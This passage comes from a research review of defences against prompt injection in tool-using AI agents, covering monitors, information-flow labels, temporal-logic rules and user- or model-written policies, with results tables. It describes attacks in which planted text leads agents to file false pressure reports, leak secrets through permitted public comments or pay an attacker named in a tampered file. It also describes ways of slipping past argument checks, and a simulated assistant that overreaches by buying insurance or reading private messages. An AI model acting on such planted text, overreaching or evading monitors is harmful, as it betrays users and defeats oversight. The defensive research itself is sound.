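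When APPA blocks a call, it also lists steps the agent could take to make the call acceptable. On 20 long office tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of runs. It completed 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35% without the suggested steps. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across two benchmarks. Kravchenko and colleagues don't report how many questions a person would have had to answer.

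### Asking about what a command did

Labels are harder to apply to shell commands, because the text of a command may not reveal which files it will read or change. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks the command while it runs. The software gives the command a label that combines the labels of the agent's context, every file the command opens and every server it contacts. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if they satisfy the policy. If they don't, the user gets one question about all of them. Network requests can't be undone, so the software checks each one before it leaves.

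Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol and an ideal approver, who rejected every call influenced by an attack and approved the rest. They compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every call it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| Tasks | Questions per completed task, sandbox | Questions per completed task, Flowsh | Completed, sandbox | Completed, Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
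| 17 office and research tasks | 6.7 | 1.2 | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| 89 command-line tasks | 9.7 | 0.4 | 77.5% | 67.8% |

Flowsh therefore reduced the number of questions by a factor of 5.8 on the first set and 22.5 on the second, but its task completion rate was eight to ten percentage points lower. Some command-line tasks failed because Flowsh shuts down background programs when a command ends, which is unrelated to labels.

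In a separate test, the attacker took full control of the model once it read planted text. In 39 of 45 such runs, the first question the user saw was about the attack. The approver needed an average of 4.1 questions to block the attack with the sandbox, compared with 1.2 with Flowsh. A user who hasn't just approved several harmless requests may be more alert, but Kim and colleagues say nobody has verified that the information Flowsh provides leads to better decisions.

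Completed office and research tasks that combined untrusted text with private data needed about 2.5 questions each, and the others needed none. When nobody was available to answer, Flowsh completed every run of the other tasks but only 6 of 27 runs of the tasks that combined untrusted text with private data.

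## What can an attacker still achieve when the policy is enforced?

An attacker can still influence anything that the policy permits. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that text the agent reads can influence which permitted effects happen but can't add new ones. For example, if the user permits the agent to disclose a budget to Alice, planted text can't make the agent send the budget to Bob, but it can change what the agent tells Alice. The theorem also takes the user's permissions as given, so it doesn't help if they are too broad.

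### False content in a permitted action

Suppose an agent at an industrial plant has to read data and write a report on the pressure. Planted text leads it to report that the pressure is normal when it isn't. The agent uses the right tool and writes to the right file, so the call complies with any policy about tools and files. Aljumaily and colleagues include a false pressure report among their test attacks. They also mention an email that the agent is allowed to send but that contains a phishing link.

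Private data can leak in a similar way if a permitted destination is public. In tests of *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system that limits what agents may do with delegated tasks, three attacks still leaked data through review comments that the agent was allowed to write on public code. A monitor that scanned outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate disclosures. The paper argues that any authorisation rule that decides by destination and label can miss such leaks, because a leak and a useful comment can have the same destination and label.

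Developers can reduce the harm by giving the agent less control over the content. For the pressure report, ordinary code could copy the sensor reading into a fixed sentence. That doesn't work for a summary of a long email, where the agent has to choose the words. A person must check the summary, or a detector must catch the planted text before it affects the agent.

### How much harm gets past a strict monitor?

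Aljumaily and colleagues measured this with 13 tasks and four monitors, each stricter than the one before:

1. The first checks only whether the task may use the tool.
2. The second also checks the call's arguments, but in a simple way.
3. The third checks the arguments more carefully, so an attacker can't evade it as easily by writing the same value differently.
4. The fourth permits only the specific actions that the task needs, and restricts where confidential data may go.

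They first counted how many of 33 working attack variants each monitor would let through. They then ran 156 attacks per monitor on each of two small open models. Finally, they simulated a fully compromised model that tries every attack available.

| Monitor | Variants admitted | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-1.5B (measured) | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B (measured) | Runs with an unauthorised effect (simulated) | Mean harm, 0 to 10 (simulated) |
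|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 33 | 66% | 86% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Tools only | 27 | 42% | 67% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Careful argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Task-specific permissions | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% | 23.1% | 0.69 |

The two real models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs under the strictest monitor, so the low success rates were due to the monitor. It also did little harm to ordinary work. The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without the monitor, and the smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked the model's own unauthorised calls.

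All 14 attacks that got past this monitor produced the false pressure report. If the 156 runs were split equally among the tasks, each task had 12 runs, and the larger model wrote the false report in all 12. The 7.7% then represents one task in 13. A test with more report-writing tasks would probably have given a higher figure.

The simulated 23.1% is likewise three tasks in 13. The harm score depends on the tool: 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 9 for changing a machine's settings and 10 for sending out confidential data. Three tasks that score 3 each give an average of 3 × 3 / 13 = 0.69 across all 13 tasks. The average is low partly because a false pressure report scores 3 even if an operator relies on it and damages the plant.

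The strictest monitor also had an advantage that real policies lack, because it permits exactly the actions that the researchers count as authorised. Its success against other attacks is therefore partly a result of how the test defines authorisation.

The simple and careful argument checks performed about equally well with the real models, but very differently in the simulation. Only the simulated attacker varied how it wrote the arguments. A test with fixed attacks can therefore make a weak check look as good as a strong one.

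*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that most evidence for enforced policies comes from fixed attacks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model, the researchers tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried only one attack template on one small model.

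Detectors can help against false content that a policy permits. When Aljumaily and colleagues combined the strictest monitor with marked untrusted text and a detector, no attack succeeded against either real model. But the attacks didn't adapt to the defences, and the smaller model completed only 44% of harmless tasks under them. In the simulation, the fully compromised model ignored the extra defences, and the 23.1% figure didn't change.

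### Which permitted actions should the agent ask about?

In the simulation, asking for confirmation only for actions with a severity score of at least 8 prevented no attacks, because the strictest monitor had already blocked every unauthorised action that scored that high.

The remaining harm came from actions with a score of only 3. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore also required approval for any action with a score of at least 3 once the agent had read untrusted text, which reduced average harm to 0.26. When they raised this second threshold from 3 to 5, file writing no longer required approval, and harm returned to 0.69. Raising the first threshold from 8 to 10 instead reduced the number of questions from 0.56 to 0.38 per task without increasing harm. When a complete policy is enforced, what the agent has read is thus a better reason to ask for approval than how dangerous the tool is.

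Nobody has tested these questions on real people or with a real model, and the simulated reviewer catches far more harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did. A false report may also be harder to recognise than a dangerous command, because the reviewer has to know the true pressure to spot it. The 0.26 figure is therefore probably too optimistic unless the approval screen shows the original reading beside the report.

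### Tasks that tell the agent to follow a document

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker has replaced the file's contents with another payment request. The user wanted the file to determine the payment, so an agent that follows the request pays the attacker. Wang and colleagues call this mis-authorisation.

Garby and colleagues encountered this problem with RANDORI, an agent they built in LLMbda. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both successes came from the same attack on a task that told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file. The researchers ran each combination of task and attack three times per model, and this one succeeded in two of three runs with GPT-5.2 and in none of six with the other two models. The overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is to give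 an agent such a task.

RANDORI's planner can endorse data in the program it writes, before the agent reads any untrusted text. Without this option, the attack failed, but the agent also had to refuse legitimate tasks that depended on a file. Completed harmless runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

CaMeL's original evaluation also included a successful attack on a payment directed by a document, which its designers considered outside the threats it was meant to stop. Two kinds of failure remain across four independent systems: RANDORI, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, which checks agents' programs using the Scala programming language. Garby and colleagues say that all four have the same remaining failures, but the payment failure was found only in RANDORI and CaMeL. In the other failure, which affected CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, the agent quoted hotel reviews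 containing the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. The direct evidence about payments therefore comes from two systems, although the same problem should arise in any system that lets a document choose the payee.

One remedy is to limit the document's influence to a choice among fixed options. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports written by strangers. A quarantined model reads each report, and the software accepts only three possible answers from it, so each report has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent. This limit holds only if the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. Many reports together can have much more influence than one.

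A menu also works for payments if the user already has a list of payees. The file can then select a supplier from the list but can't add a new account. For a new payee, the user has to confirm the account, preferably by checking it with the supplier rather than the file.

### Permitted steps in a harmful order

CaMeL's capabilities show where the data in a call came from, and running totals can limit spending within a time window. Neither can enforce a rule that depends on the order of steps, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network".

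CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks such rules before the agent uses any tool. It can do this because CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance.

1. The software converts the program into a diagram of states, with a branch for each path the program might take.
2. It marks each state with relevant facts, such as which tools the program has already called and which arguments are tainted.
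3. A model checker, a program that searches all the paths, looks for one that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds one, the software describes that path to the planner and asks for a corrected program. Otherwise, CaMeL runs the program with its usual checks.

The rules use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Two examples are:

Always(disconnect computer ⇒ approval already requested)

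Always(open incident ticket ⇒ Eventually(resolve or escalate ticket))

The second rule covers harm caused by omission. For example, planted text might lead an agent to ignore a real security alert. A confirmation step can't prevent this, because there is no tool call to confirm.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and one unsafe program to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL that tracks only taint caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what the new kinds of rule can catch but doesn't measure how common such attacks are. In a second test, CaMeLoT caught all four unsafe programs that a model wrote in response to requests such as one to skip approval to save time.

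CaMeLoT can't replace the checks that CaMeL makes while the program runs. It could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo, and the others depend on facts such as who may currently read a file. It also treats uncertain data as tainted and analyzes paths that the program would never take, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

Agents that choose one step at a time have no complete program to check. *Sapien* (2026) handles this by allowing a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could still lead to a permitted sequence. *VIGIL* (2026) also applies its rules to the whole run.

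Rules about history can be more accurate as well as broader. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee appears in the user's past transactions in the harmless run, but the payee's account appears only in an email in the attacked run. The paper also tests two rules on recorded AgentDojo runs, one that flags every transfer and one that flags only transfers to unknown payees. Flagging only unknown payees reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks detected from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, though false alarms also fell in runs from other models. The history must come from a source that an attacker can't write to, such as the bank's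 own response to the agent's request.

### Wrong labels and missing rules

A policy can fail even if the software enforces it perfectly. *ToolGuardian* notes that a system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, because its rules may omit an exception or rely on an incorrect fact about a tool.

Labels are one source of such errors. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then ask more questions or refuse more tasks.

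Automatic labels make mistakes too. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools by their possible consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, from their descriptions alone. In a simulation where rules banned whole categories, relying on these labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been banned and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the share of banned tools let through to 11%, but raised the share of other tools wrongly stopped to 7%. Most of the dangerous mistakes remained because the model was confident about them. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions, which could make the labels even less reliable.

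Aljumaily and colleagues simulated incomplete policies by keeping each rule with a fixed probability, then measured the average harm that a fully compromised model could cause.

| Chance that each rule is present | Harm with no questions | Harm when asking about severe actions | Harm when also asking after untrusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
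| 60% | 3.21 | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.67 | 4.43 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Questions about severe actions are useless when the policy is complete, but they help when rules are missing or the software loses track of taint. In a simulation with the third monitor and no working taint tracking, severe actions went through in 1.7% of runs when the agent asked about actions scoring 8 or higher, and in 7.7% when it asked only about those scoring 10. A developer who isn't sure the policy is complete should therefore keep some questions that seem unnecessary.

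### Can users write their own policies?

Users may not write a rule that protects them, even though they know best what they want. In August 2026, Yan tested this by having 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, meaning actions that the user's request didn't cover, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

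One group approved or rejected each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that were overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote own rules |
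|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They differed from the model-assisted group by 14.5 points, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some participants only to the group that wrote rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The gap was similar among the 94 people recruited before that.

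The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions the assistant carried out in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any required action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, because they didn't know in advance which actions a rule would cover.

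It is less clear why this group approved more of the actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test that. The approval rates are also hard to compare because only people who chose "ask" saw these questions.

The overreach came from the simulated assistant's script, not from a prompt injection. Some of it was harmless or even useful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone who was asked allowed. Without that call, the approval rates would be 32% for people who approved everything and 61% for those who wrote rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference. The study shows that people often accept plausible extras, which an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't measure how they respond to an attack.

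Yan suggests that the software could use a user's decisions to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient. This might help people who find a whole category too broad to judge, but approvals given out of fatigue would be a poor basis for a rule.

### Can a model write the policy?

Models can write rules quickly, but they often leave out conditions. Wang and colleagues report that automatic generation for AgentSpec, a rule system for agents, found only 70.96% of the necessary rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that when models were asked to write policies directly, they omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that needed one, and the status condition from 44%. Similarly, a rule about "the assigned nurse" can end up giving access to every nurse. The resulting policy is valid code and may seem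 to work well. Users may never notice that it permits too much, though they soon complain when a rule blocks their work.

Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the chance of error by limiting what the model can write. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's request and selects from a fixed set of rule types, such as "do A before B". Ordinary software then converts its choices into temporal logic. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks (87.6%). Because it reads only the request, text planted in an email or web page can't influence the rules. But a vague request gives the model little information for choosing rules, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent with no earlier experience of the user tends to interpret such requests broadly.

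Organisations can instead start from their written instructions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one model turns such instructions into rules and another criticises the rules. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the instructions than earlier handwritten ones. Wider coverage still doesn't guarantee that each rule is right. In tests of *AIR* (2026), rules written by GPT-5 worked well overall, but some were too specific to the examples and others were too abstract to be useful. The paper recommends that people check and correct the rules.

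*ActGov* (2026) includes that check in its design. A model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. Software verifies that the new rules preserve fixed security conditions, and an administrator reviews the rules before they take effect. The administrator's decision applies to every later run, so a mistake can do more damage than one wrong answer to a confirmation step. But the administrator can take more time to decide and can test the rules on known attacks first.
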